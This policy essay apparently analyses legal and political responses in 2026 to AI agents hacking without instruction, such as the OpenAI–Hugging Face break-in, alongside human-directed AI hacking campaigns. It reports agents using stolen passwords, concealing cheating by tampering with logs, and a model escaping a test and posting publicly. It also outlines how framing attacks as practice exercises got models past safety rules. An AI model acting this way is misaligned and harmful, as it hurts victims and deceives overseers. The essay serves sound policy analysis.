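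Blaming the developer also affects which remedy people want. Officials can punish OpenAI if it was reckless, or demand better sandboxes if its sandbox was poor, but neither response addresses a model's tendency to cheat when it can't solve a task. Anthropic found this tendency in its own models, despite different management and training. Blumenthal came closer to addressing it when he asked why OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra, a new model whose reasoning was harder to monitor, while it was still explaining what its previous models had done.

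## August to December 2026: whom the law can hold responsible

Unlike the officials who wrote to OpenAI, a prosecutor cannot treat the company as a culprit without naming an offence. The obvious candidate is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main American law against hacking.

On June 2, 2026, six weeks before the public heard of the Hugging Face break-in, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which directs the attorney general to give priority to Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) cases that involve AI. According to *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), a legal alert from the firm Ballard Spahr, the order covers anyone who "utilizes AI" to get into a computer illegally, including by "employing AI agents". Both phrases assume that a person is using the AI. To address misuse, the president only had to order the enforcement of an existing statute.

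### What the hacking law requires

Congress passed the CFAA in 1986, when the internet linked about 2,000 computers, according to EFF's *Rebooting the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* (2025). The act covers much more than break-ins. *Cybercrime and the Law* (Berris, 2020), a report for members of Congress, counts seven categories of offence, including obtaining national security secrets and trespassing in a government computer. The offences most relevant to AI agents share several elements.

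Under anti-hacking law, somebody must have accessed a computer. That party is easy to identify when a criminal works through an agent, but harder when several parties direct the agent. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025 over an assistant that shops on Amazon for its users. The assistant sends screenshots from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions. The law firm Shumaker describes such technical details as critical to the appeals court's analysis. Identifying the responsible party was simpler in the July break-in, because OpenAI ran the agents itself and no customer was involved.

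The access must also be unauthorised. EFF, a digital rights group, has long complained that the act does not explain what this means, and courts have disagreed about whether the act covers people who misuse access they legitimately have. That dispute hardly matters for an agent that uses a stranger's password, since its access is unauthorised under any interpretation.

The difficult element is the defendant's state of mind. Prosecutors must prove intentional access for stealing information, intent to defraud for computer fraud, and intent to do damage for sending harmful code. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Justice Department guidance that the defendant must also have known the facts that made the access unauthorised at the time.

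The table applies these elements to the criminal who tells an agent to rob the payments company and to a developer whose agent breaks in without being told to.

| Element | Criminal who directs the agent | Developer whose agent broke in unasked |
|---|---|---|
| Access to a computer | Yes, through the agent | Arguably, if the developer was running the agent |
| No authorisation | Yes | Yes |
| Intent to get in | Yes, and the instructions are evidence of it | No, unless somebody at the company wanted the break-in |
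| Knowledge that the access was unauthorised | Yes | Perhaps only in the agent's own records |
| Information taken or damage done | Yes | Often |

The developer does not meet the table's two requirements about state of mind, although the victim's loss may be identical. Alston & Bird (2026), another law firm, similarly contrasts a human who commits a crime by knowingly exploiting a previously unknown flaw to enter another organisation's systems with a rogue agent that may only be pursuing its assigned goal by methods nobody approved.

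Prosecutors have other options against the criminal, such as the federal wire fraud law, which the Congressional Research Service's *Cybercrime and the Law* describes as a frequent tool in computer cases. That law also requires knowing or willing participation in a scheme to defraud.

The criminal cannot easily blame the agent for going too far, either. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program that copied itself across university, government and military computers and crashed many of them. He had not meant to crash them, but an appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991 because the law required only that he intend the access, not the damage. The person behind JadePuffer, the ransomware attack in which an agent deleted whole databases, would have the same trouble arguing that he had wanted only a ransom.

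### Can recklessness replace intent?

Cohen and colleagues think the Morris case could also put developers at legal risk. They point to a clause of the CFAA that punishes anyone who intentionally enters a computer without authorisation and recklessly causes damage. A company that gives a model hacking tasks, switches off its safeguards and leaves it with some internet access has arguably disregarded a known risk. They also cite a 2021 case in which a court accepted that Porsche might have had the necessary intent when a remote software update damaged a customer's car, even though nobody had wanted the damage.

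Their argument is incomplete because "recklessly" in that clause applies to the damage, and the access must still be intentional. Morris released his program to get into other people's computers, and Porsche meant its update to reach its customers' cars, but OpenAI meant its agents to attack practice targets. To convict OpenAI, a court would have to treat a decision to run a risky test as a decision to access Hugging Face's computers. By August, no court had ruled on how to assess intent when an AI system causes the intrusion.

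The executive order doesn't close the gap, because a president can change which crimes prosecutors pursue first but can't remove an element of a crime. Cohen and colleagues nevertheless advise companies to write down why they removed each safeguard and who approved it, since a documented risk analysis can be an effective defence. If the analysis was careless, the same document would be evidence against the company.

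### If a human had done it

Within days of OpenAI's disclosure, Above the Law's *OpenAI’s New Model Hacked A Website On Its Own* argued that the company's announcement seemed to contain every element of a CFAA violation. An article from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, said the same acts would be a felony if a human committed them.

At a Senate hearing on rogue AI agents chaired by Josh Hawley on September 30, Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, suggested replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in any long report on the incident. He said the result would read like "a criminal indictment containing the defendant's own confession of guilt".

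This works very well for the conduct. The agents used other people's passwords, took data and recorded that the attack was "arguably unauthorized". Chris Painter, the president of METR, told the same hearing that the agents had spent days trying to conceal their cheating, partly by interfering with logs (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). Prosecutors value such evidence because people rarely hide what they believe they are allowed to do. An employee's guilt would also extend to the company, because American courts have accepted since 1909 that a corporation can be guilty of a crime that an employee commits on the job and partly for the company's benefit.

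But the substitution adds what the story lacked, a person whose intentions count in law. It therefore shows how much criminal law depends on a human culprit, not that OpenAI committed a crime. Ohm appears to agree. According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), he told the senators that the need to prove intent could limit the use of hacking laws, and he asked Congress for new ones.

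Leonard Bailey, who used to head the cybersecurity unit in the Justice Department's computer crime section, told Johnson more bluntly that he "would not be looking at a CFAA charge as the statute exists today". Bailey helped develop the policies that moved the department away from prosecuting well-meaning security researchers, so he knows how its lawyers choose cases. His prediction of what prosecutors will do is probably the best one, because no human at OpenAI is known to have asked for the attack and a jury would have to be sure that somebody had intended it. That prediction would change if the company's logs showed that an engineer had watched the break-in and let it continue.

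Bailey also doubts that amending the CFAA would help, because such laws are supposed to be neutral about technology. This argument is less convincing, because Congress could impose a duty on anyone who runs software that can break into computers unprompted, and the law would apply equally to an AI agent and to a program like Morris's.

Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at the firm Rimon, thinks developers have lost their best excuse, which was that they didn't know their agents might break out. He told Johnson that only the first company whose agents broke out could say this, and that nobody could after a second, third or fourth case.

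Anthropic found three incidents in July. If it ran the same number of tests again with the same flaws, the chance of at least one more incident would be about 95%. On Stone's theory, a developer that did this would be taking a deliberate risk. But Anthropic did not plan to keep the same flaws, and each repair gives a developer a new reason to expect the next test to be safe.

The wording of the statute is also a problem for Kajunju's argument. In 1986 Congress replaced "knowingly" with "intentionally" in the clause on obtaining information, to spare people who stumble into somebody else's files. A prosecutor could therefore prove that a developer knew a break-in was likely and still lose. It also matters when OpenAI found out that its agents had attacked RubyGems, a public library of program code, because the company could not have learned from the attack before then. The attack happened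 in May but came to light only after July.

Kajunju admits that applying the CFAA would be complicated. His point about repetition is much stronger in a civil court, where a company can be liable for harm it should have foreseen.

### Negligence and consumer protection

A victim who sues for negligence has to show that the developer failed to take reasonable precautions against a foreseeable harm. Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* reported that legal experts expected foreseeability to become easier to prove as break-ins became more frequent. If the haulage firm's agent was the first to use a stranger's leaked password, its developer might escape liability, but probably not if the agent was the tenth.

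The victims have shown little interest in suing. Hugging Face's known losses were largely the time its staff spent investigating and repairing the damage, and many states restrict negligence claims for purely financial loss. The CFAA also allows victims to sue, but only if they can prove a violation, which again raises the question of intent.

State attorneys general can act without waiting for a victim. On August 24, Steve Marshall of Alabama announced a subpoena to OpenAI under the state's consumer-protection law. Kanchwala, in *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*, reports that Marshall was examining OpenAI's "complete lack of oversight and adequate safeguards". OpenAI responded that it was reviewing the incident with outside advisers and would give the relevant authorities a technical report and publish its findings.

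A consumer law seems an odd basis for a case here, since OpenAI was testing a model that it had not sold to anybody. MLex (2026), a news service on regulation, found lawyers divided. Vivian Dong, of the non-profit group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), suggested a false-advertising case. OpenAI promotes itself as careful, so a state could compare its public statements on safety with its practice. Daniel Wilf-Townsend, a Georgetown law professor, noted that such laws are most flexible when used by attorneys general, who need not identify a particular consumer, and that Alabama's law ends with a catch-all clause against "unconscionable" conduct.

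Alan Raul, the president of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, called this a "stretch". He thought a creative lawyer could make the argument but a wise judge would reject it, because the test was internal and did not affect consumers directly. Hugging Face's policy manager, Ian Reynolds, had said the intruder read no users' records.

Raul is probably right about the break-in itself. The false-advertising theory is stronger because it concerns what OpenAI told the public and doesn't depend on anyone's intention to attack Hugging Face. It would still require proof that a specific statement was misleading when OpenAI made it, and general promises to take safety seriously are hard to prove false. At the end of August, the matter was still under investigation, and a subpoena only obliges a company to produce evidence.

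The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces a national ban on unfair and deceptive practices, could use similar arguments. Ohm recommended this law as one basis for holding developers to account, and some of Johnson's interviewees thought the commission could treat unauthorised hacking by agents as an unfair practice. The FTC had not brought such a case when they spoke in early October. Congress has defined an unfair practice as one likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh, so Raul's objection applies here too. The FTC also usually can't fine a company for a first unfair practice unless the company has broken a specific rule or an earlier order.

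Laws written for AI did not fill the gap. California, Illinois and New York had passed transparency laws by August. MLex found that only California's was in effect, and that its reporting rules did not clearly cover an incident without deaths or serious damage.

### The lawsuit against OpenAI

On September 29 LASST, the group Dong works for, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. *OpenAI is sued over the rogue agents that hacked Hugging Face* (Constantin, 2026) cites a CNBC report that this appeared to be the first public case seeking to hold a developer liable for harm by its rogue systems. LASST is asking for a court order that bars OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's computers without permission, and is not asking for money.

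LASST is suing OpenAI under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets private parties sue over unlawful business practices. It says OpenAI broke the state's anti-hacking law. The complaint also relies on AB 316, a California law that prevents a company from defending itself by arguing that its AI caused the harm autonomously. According to the complaint, lawmakers passed AB 316 after warnings that AI could act outside human control.

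AB 316 comes close to a legal answer to Danaher's retribution gap by removing the defence of blaming the agents, but whoever brings a case must still prove the rest of it. California's hacking offences generally require a defendant to act knowingly, so OpenAI can still argue that nobody at the company knew what the agents were doing.

LASST must also show that the incident harmed it, because Hugging Face is not a party. LASST says it had to divert staff and money to deal with the hack. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in 2023 from a doctors' association that had spent staff time opposing an insurer's policy, so this one could succeed. But a judge may doubt that bringing this case did LASST much harm, since it was founded to bring cases about dangerous technology.

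OpenAI called what happened at Hugging Face "a serious incident" and the lawsuit "completely without merit". When Constantin reported this, the case was one day old and no judge had ruled on it. LASST argues that OpenAI's agents will probably break out again, and cites the attacks on RubyGems and Australian government websites. If the lawsuit succeeds, the court would order OpenAI to obey a law it already has to obey, but a judge would also have a reason to examine the company's precautions after any further break-in.

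### A bill that would create a culprit

If existing law cannot hold a developer responsible when its agent breaks into a system unasked, Congress can pass a law that does. On October 1 Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. Reports disagreed about whether they had introduced it yet. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, wrote that they had, while LaCasse, in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, wrote that they had announced plans to. Hawley's press release, which Targeted News Service carried, used the word "announced".

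The Taiwanese reporter 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, describes the bill as an amendment to the CFAA with separate tests for operators and developers. Operators, the people who put an agent to work, would face criminal and civil liability if they knew that it would recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking. Developers would face the same liability if they failed to install reasonable safeguards against hacking and knew, or should have known, that their agent could hack. The US and state attorneys general could bring cases.

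The phrase "should have known" is the important change because it replaces intent with carelessness. Developers now test their leading models for hacking ability and publish the results, so few could deny knowing about it. Trials would instead be about whether the safeguards were reasonable, much as they are after an industrial accident. Murphy wants executives to risk prison, a punishment Danaher thought the public would still want if only companies paid. Prison is also a severe penalty for carelessness, and Danaher's worry about convicting people who do not deserve it would apply to a manager who never saw the warning signs.

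Hawley explained the bill to the hearing by saying, "If you break it, you pay for it." He described AI agents as products whose makers should answer for reckless design, and gave a crashed hospital emergency room and a closed bank as examples.

Ohm proposed going further for the worst harms, with strict liability when agents cause physical injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure. Under strict liability, a developer pays even if it took every reasonable precaution. The rule would apply even without a culprit, but it would not have applied to the Hugging Face case, where nobody was hurt and no critical infrastructure failed.

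Most of Hawley's fellow Republicans on the subcommittee had other priorities. Rick Scott and Joni Ernst spoke about the need to compete with China, although no Chinese person or company had any part in the break-in. Politicians evidently didn't need a foreign culprit as a reason to keep racing, though one had seemed to give them their reason after the Chinese espionage operation that used Claude. The previous day, Trump had announced that AI executives had signed a set of safety commitments, which he called "morally binding".

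### The other bills in Congress

Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The table shows the main proposals on dangerous or uncontrolled AI, none of which is law.

| Proposal | Danger it addresses | Latest reported step |
|---|---|---|
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Hacking by agents, whether their operators wanted it or not | Announced October 1 |
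| AI Kill Switch Act | Models that a developer may need to stop | Introduced in late July |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's testing bill | Both loss of control and weaponisation by foreign adversaries | Introduced in September 2025 |
| FRONTIER Act | Catastrophic risk from advanced models | Introduced July 23, later revised |
| MONITOR Act | Dangerous advanced models in general | Introduced by early December |
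| SAFE AI Act | Dangerous models, and unintended actions that harm outsiders | Discussion draft |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Superintelligent AI, whoever controls it | Introduced in September |

The Kill Switch Act has the clearest connection to the break-ins. It would require companies to keep the ability to shut down, slow or suspend their models. Lieu introduced it with a Republican, Nathaniel Moran, after OpenAI's disclosure. *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) cites unauthorised hacks by AI models as the reason for urgency. A switch would be most useful once somebody has noticed the problem, but OpenAI noticed its agents' intrusion only after Hugging Face had stopped it.

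Blumenthal used the September hearing to promote the testing bill that he and Hawley had written before the break-ins. It would have the Department of Energy test advanced AI for "adverse AI incidents", a term that covers misuse, loss of control, and serious damage to civil liberties or the labour market. A separate House bill from June covered incident reporting. The July break-in then gave supporters of both bills a better example.

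Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act two days after OpenAI's disclosure, so most of the drafting must have come earlier. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes him on "catastrophic risk" and "serious safety incidents" but not on Hugging Face. The bill would have required the largest developers to undergo independent audits and report incidents, and would have replaced differing state rules with uniform national standards.

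By December Lori Trahan, a Democrat who had co-sponsored the original, was promoting a revised version. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares it with the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Hashim and colleagues call it a remarkable shift that none of the bills would override stronger state laws. The break-ins may have contributed to this shift, but so may the rise in AI-assisted crime that autumn.

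Trahan's version is the least prescriptive of the three and contains no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a full licensing system, requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. This would address both dangers in the same way, since a regulator could refuse a model because it helps criminals or because it breaks out of its tests. But a release licence would not by itself have prevented the Hugging Face incident, which happened during a test inside the company.

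The SAFE AI Act deals more directly than the other two with harm that nobody intended. It would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties and place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could observe tests like the one in July. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Its three sponsors include one Republican, Celeste Maloy. It has not yet completed the first formal step in Congress, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

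The most drastic bill came from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. According to a November description in the magazine *Reason*, it would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. Casar had earlier led the August letter to OpenAI, in which members of the U.S. House of Representatives asked for federal guardrails to prevent another such incident. Under such a ban, the difference between misuse and misalignment would be irrelevant, because a company would break the law by building a prohibited system.

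How the law would treat the invoice case depends on which bill passes, if any does. Under the SAFE AI draft, the payments company could try to recover its $2 million from the developer even though nobody had wanted the theft. Under Hawley and Murphy's bill, the company would also have to show that the developer's safeguards were unreasonable. The MONITOR Act might have kept the agent off the market, but only if an examiner had noticed that it used other people's passwords.

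## September to December 2026: a wave of AI-assisted attacks, and the two responses compared

In the autumn of 2026, criminals and spies used AI agents to break into computers far more often than before. Congress was still debating who should be held responsible when agents break in without being told to. Misuse and misalignment had now caused the same kind of harm within a few months of each other, so the responses to them can be compared more closely than in earlier cases. If a human culprit strengthens the political response, governments should have reacted more strongly to the autumn attacks than to the July break-ins.

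### A free tool for attackers

On September 10 Anthropic published a report about people who had misused its models. *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (Otto, 2026) mentions a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations and a group of Chinese undergraduates who produced exploits, programs that take advantage of software flaws. Anthropic could catch these people because they were using its service.

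Many attackers that autumn relied instead on "agentic offensive frameworks", software that connects an AI model to hacking tools so that the model can look for flaws, break in and copy data with little human help. The best known, ARTEX, is a free tool for testing a network's defences. According to ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), attackers were abusing it within weeks of its release in July, though people still chose the targets and supervised the attacks. ARTEX disappeared from the code-sharing site GitHub on October 8, but it kept spreading. A count of ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet between June and late November found 8,427, about 90% of which first appeared after October 8. Some belonged to researchers and legitimate testers.

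The head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Richard Horne, warned on November 3 that the country might soon face an "unprecedented rise" in cyber incidents. Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts could see software companies fixing far more flaws at that point, but could not see attackers exploiting more of them. Three weeks later the NCSC announced that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Both accounts could be true if victims took several weeks to notice and report the intrusions.

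Otto (2026), in *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks*, reports Italian officials' detailed account of one campaign. The attackers ran six agents. One assigned tasks and checked the results, while the other five gathered information, mapped targets, found flaws, broke in and kept the access open. Built-in instructions to treat the hacking as a practice exercise got the AI model past its safety rules. The operators of GTG-1002, the Chinese espionage campaign that used Claude, had told the model much the same thing. Anthropic's models had also treated real companies as part of an exercise during the break-ins disclosed in July, although Anthropic had misled them by accident.

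### Advice for the victims

On December 5 the FBI warned that attackers had been running such campaigns since at least October against several critical sectors, including government and law enforcement. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) lists about 100 internet addresses linked to the attackers and gives long instructions for keeping them out. The bureau announced no arrests or charges and did not say who was responsible (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*).

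Other governments also focused on defence. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its Canadian counterpart published guidance, and Switzerland, Italy and Germany issued similar alerts. Canada's government warned that it might take some of its web pages offline for repairs. Otto reports that investigators had linked the frameworks to breaches at the CIA, the Treasury and the College Board, which runs university entrance exams. Even so, none of the alerts announced a sanction, an arrest or a new duty for AI developers.

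A practical reason for this was that officials could easily reach only the organisations with weak security. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC blamed the rise on frameworks combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". API resellers sell other people access to a company's model. A developer cannot switch off an open model running on an attacker's own computer. Whoever wrote ARTEX could say that it was a testing tool, and the attackers were mostly unknown.

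British officials blamed these same people. The NCSC wrote that best practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen, and that attackers were using no new weaknesses. In *Cyber chief*, the agency complained that "tech on the cheap" had left British organisations exposed, and called for urgent investment. In Deborah Stone's terms, this is a causal story about carelessness in which the victim is the careless party. The advice may be correct, but it gives readers no reason to think the government should examine how companies build or release AI models.

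A suspected culprit emerged in early December. Political Wire's *China Hacked Several U.S. Agencies* (2026) quotes a *New York Times* report of December 4 that hackers tied to China were most likely responsible for several intrusions, including into sensitive networks used by the CIA and the FBI. IANS's *China-linked hackers likely breached CIA, FBI systems with AI tool* (2026) adds the Agriculture Department to the list of victims. The FBI issued its warning a day after the *Times* report and still did not name a culprit. If the theory about culprits is right, the response should now become stronger, but one day is too short to test that.

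Police and intelligence agencies may also have done more than they announced. The United States rarely publicises its retaliation against foreign hackers, and prosecutors often take months or years to bring charges. The public record therefore understates the response to misuse more than the response to misalignment, which consisted largely of letters that politicians intended to be public.

### From "hoax" to task force

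President Trump's public position changed in the same months. On September 14 he called the idea that AI would take over the world and destroy humanity "a HOAX" and described efforts to limit the technology as part of a "SICK conspiracy" (The Daily News, *Trump calls AI risks a ‘hoax,’ claims ‘conspiracy’ against AI, data centers*, 2026). ABC News reported that he considered himself a sufficient guardrail against rogue AI (*Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*, 2026). Twenty days after the hoax remarks, he announced a "Super Intelligence Force", led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to coordinate federal work on AI.

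The immediate trigger was a White House meeting the week before. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the heads of AI companies signed a voluntary accord there to, in effect, police themselves. Neither this report nor CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* ties the decision to a particular attack or break-in. The autumn attacks are an unlikely cause, since the FBI did not issue its first alert about ARTEX until November 13. The July break-ins and the September 30 Senate hearing came early enough to have influenced Trump, but lobbying, the approaching midterm elections and disputes inside the government could have influenced him too. Curi (2026), in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*, describes the group's task as reconciling "fiercely divided Cabinet factions".

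The turn was also smaller than it looks. The president said the task force would keep America in the lead and protect the interests of all Americans, and someone who thinks an AI takeover is a hoax could want both. Putting an intelligence director in charge fits the idea that governments most easily understand AI in terms of enemies, but the other members included the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. The group had adopted a charter by mid-October, as Gold (2026) reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*.

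Trump's conduct supports the original claim better than Congress's does. In June his administration made Anthropic switch off two models because it feared that people would misuse them. In September, after AI models had broken into real companies without anyone asking them to, he dismissed the fear of rogue AI. The administration's quarrel with Anthropic may explain some of the difference, but his fear of foreign hackers and dismissal of rogue AI are consistent with the claim.

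### Thirteen days in both cases

The table compares three cases of misuse with two of misalignment. An official action here means a formal request to a company, an investigation or an order. Statements, general advice and newly announced bills do not count.

| Case | Harm | Culprit | AI's part | Days to first official action | Highest step | Main target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 (misuse) | A handful of break-ins, cost unknown | Chinese state group | 80 to 90% of the tactical work | 13 | Inquiry | China and defenders |
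| Grok images (misuse) | About three million sexualised images | Many users | Made the images | Under three weeks, no exact start | Binding rules | Developer and users |
| Autumn attacks (misuse) | Breaches at agencies and companies in several countries | Mostly unknown, China suspected in some | Much of the work, under human direction | No single disclosure to count from | Inquiry | Defenders |
| Hugging Face (misalignment) | Internal datasets and passwords exposed | OpenAI, in the officials' view | Every step of the attack | 13 | Inquiry | Developer |
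| Anthropic's tests (misalignment) | Three organisations breached, by the first count | Anthropic and its testing partner | Every step of the attacks | 11 | Inquiry | Developer |

The Hugging Face count starts on July 21, when OpenAI disclosed that its models were responsible. Officials published their letters 13 days later, on August 3. Alabama announced its subpoena on August 24, after 34 days, and Senator Hawley's letter followed on September 9, after 50 days.

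Anthropic disclosed GTG-1002 on November 13, 2025. The House Committee on Homeland Security wrote to the company on November 26, again an interval of 13 days. Its subcommittees held their hearing on December 17, 34 days after the disclosure, the same interval that separated OpenAI's disclosure from Alabama's subpoena.

The match is a coincidence, but it counts against the idea that officials reacted faster to one kind of danger. They did, however, use the time differently. By day 34, Congress had heard from a cooperative witness in the espionage case and talked about China, while in the Hugging Face case a state was demanding evidence from a suspect. By day 50 of the espionage case, January 2, 2026, Congress had turned to other matters.

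These counts depend on the definition of an official action. Two members of Congress unveiled a bill one day after OpenAI's disclosure, and nothing comparable followed GTG-1002, so a looser definition would make the response to Hugging Face look much faster. One of the August letters was dated July 31. The autumn attacks have no equivalent starting point, because officials announced them. The FBI traced malicious use of ARTEX to at least August and issued its alert on November 13, a delay of 74 to 104 days, but officials may not have known about the attacks for most of that time.

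Judged by the highest step reached in the table, neither misuse nor misalignment drew the stronger response overall. The only case that led to new binding rules, the Grok images, was one of misuse. But both misalignment incidents drew a response aimed at the developer, while two of the three misuse cases did not. Including the Mexican breach, in which an unknown attacker used Claude against government agencies, would make that three of four. For people who worry about AI itself, a response that targets developers matters more than further advice on passwords.

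### Why did July break through?

*What Makes a Warning Shot?*, an essay from early August 2026, asked why officials had reacted to the Hugging Face incident after ignoring so many earlier warning signs. Most of the ignored signs it listed were cases of misuse, including GTG-1002, the Mexican breach and the JadePuffer ransomware attack. If the list is representative, misuse makes a weaker warning than misalignment, contrary to the claim that it makes a stronger one.

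The list is not quite representative. It leaves out the Grok images, which produced a stronger response than anything on it, and it includes a sign of misalignment that officials also ignored. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that its Mythos model had escaped from a closed test environment, as testers had asked it to, and had then posted on public web pages, which no one had asked it to do. The report was in a 244-page document that few officials are likely to have opened.

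The essay concludes that the way an incident is presented matters a great deal, and that who describes it matters as much as what happened. In July and August, companies with authority stressed that their incidents were important. JadePuffer, by contrast, got little attention outside specialist cybersecurity publications, and the details of the Mexican breach came from little-known security firms rather than from Anthropic.

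This explains attention well, but not what officials did in response. Anthropic published a dedicated report on GTG-1002 and got front-page coverage, but the essay itself calls the result a "sleepy congressional hearing". Few storytellers have more authority than the FBI, CISA and the NCSC, which all stressed in the autumn that the attacks were serious, but the outcome was advice. OpenAI's account did lead to action, partly because officials compared it with news reports and thought the company had left things out.

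Novelty does not explain the difference either. GTG-1002, the Mythos escape and JadePuffer were all presented as firsts of some kind. Meta's disclosure in early August was at least the third of its kind in three weeks, and a senator responded within days. The first incident may have prepared officials to take the next one seriously, in which case repetition would strengthen the political response, at least for a while.

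If severity means damage, the theft of Mexican records should have drawn the stronger response. The essay describes hundreds of millions of stolen records, including the files of domestic violence victims, while Hugging Face lost some internal data and a good deal of staff time. Severity could also mean how capable the AI appeared to be. The essay suggests that officials may have singled out OpenAI because its models had found and used a previously unknown flaw, which Anthropic's had not. But the letters from the attorneys general focus on missing controls and ignored warnings, so the quality of the hacking was probably a minor consideration for them.

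A model that breaks out of a laboratory is also a familiar film plot. The essay grants that this made the July incident "a damn good story", and officials used the same vocabulary when they wrote of escapes and rogue agents. Under the original claim, the resemblance should be a weakness, because people are supposed to treat a machine with a character as a joke, but in July it seems to have helped. The Mythos escape in April had the same plot and drew no audience, so a film-like story still has to be told outside a technical appendix to get attention.

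American officials may have cared more about the Hugging Face case than about Mexican taxpayers because Hugging Face is based in New York, but that doesn't explain why Mexico's own government said so little. The autumn attacks are a better test of whether a domestic victim matters, because their targets included the CIA and the public response still consisted of guidance. Having a domestic company to blame seems to have mattered more. Officials could subpoena OpenAI in the Hugging Face case, whereas the autumn attacks left them with only free software and suspects abroad.

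Supporters of regulation had bills ready before July, and political scientists expect having bills ready to help. These bills gave officials something to promote after the break-ins, but they cannot explain why the break-ins made officials want to promote anything. Hawley and Blumenthal's proposal for testing advanced models, for example, dated from September 2025 and already covered foreign adversaries' use of AI as a weapon. The espionage case two months later involved exactly that use, yet it did not obviously help the bill.

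The factor that best fits the cases is whether officials could reach a company and were willing to blame it. It separates Grok and Hugging Face from the autumn attacks, and it fits GTG-1002, where officials could reach the company but nobody in Congress wanted to blame it. Still, five cases can't rule out a combination of factors, and the essay's point about the storyteller probably explains why nobody got as far as looking for a company after the Mexican breach or JadePuffer.

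### Will officials see only a cybersecurity problem?

Some people who want limits on advanced AI worry that governments will respond to misalignment incidents by regulating computer security and nothing else. The harm in July was hacking, so much of the official response focused on computer security. A cybersecurity subcommittee asked OpenAI for a briefing, Australia's cyber intelligence agency issued advice, and Hawley's bill would amend the hacking law. The autumn attacks make it more natural to see misalignment as a security problem, because the same agencies now face both agents directed by people and agents acting on their own, and the same security fixes keep out both.

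Such a response would have solved only part of the problem in the invoice case. Better security at the payments company would have stopped the haulage firm's agent from using a leaked password, but the agent would still have been ready to break rules to finish its task. It might next forge a delivery note, which no firewall would detect. A model can also quietly delete its developer's test results, or give a minister slanted advice, without breaking into anything.

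But security measures can accidentally help with misalignment too. The FBI recommends that any internal AI tool that reads outside material, such as suppliers' invoices, be unable to start a payment until a human has approved it. This is meant to stop criminals who hide instructions in the invoices. If the haulage firm had followed this advice, its agent could not have moved $2 million unprompted, provided the employee who approved payments checked where the money was coming from.

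Some officials also asked for more than the worry implies. The House Democrats' letter of August 10, for example, included questions about how OpenAI had trained its models. Such questions came mostly from members who already took loss of control seriously. This supports a milder version of the worry, which is that people learn about misalignment from an incident only if someone has already explained it to them.

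### Uncontrolled AI as a hostile power

A more hopeful argument is that leaders will act without waiting for a disaster once they understand that uncontrolled AI threatens their own lives. They would then treat it like a rival state preparing for war, and the lack of a human culprit wouldn't matter because the AI itself would be the enemy.

The autumn provides some evidence against this. Trump had heard the warning and called it a hoax, so hearing it is evidently not enough. Leaders also have to believe it, and people can reject a frightening idea for many reasons besides ignorance, including dislike of the people spreading it. Officials who suspect China of breaking into the CIA also have a familiar enemy competing for their attention, and many of them think the answer is to build better AI sooner.

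The precedent of nuclear weapons is only partly encouraging. After the Second World War, the United States and the Soviet Union both said they wanted complete nuclear disarmament, but they could not agree on the details, and each built thousands of warheads. Both governments took the weapon seriously but feared each other more. Even if leaders come to see uncontrolled AI as a hostile power, they may decide that a rival state is the more urgent threat.

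### What voters thought before July

Polls could show whether the break-ins alarmed people more than the crimes did, but only if pollsters asked the same questions before and after. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) provides a baseline, a survey of 1,007 likely American voters taken on June 10 and 11, almost six weeks before OpenAI's disclosure.

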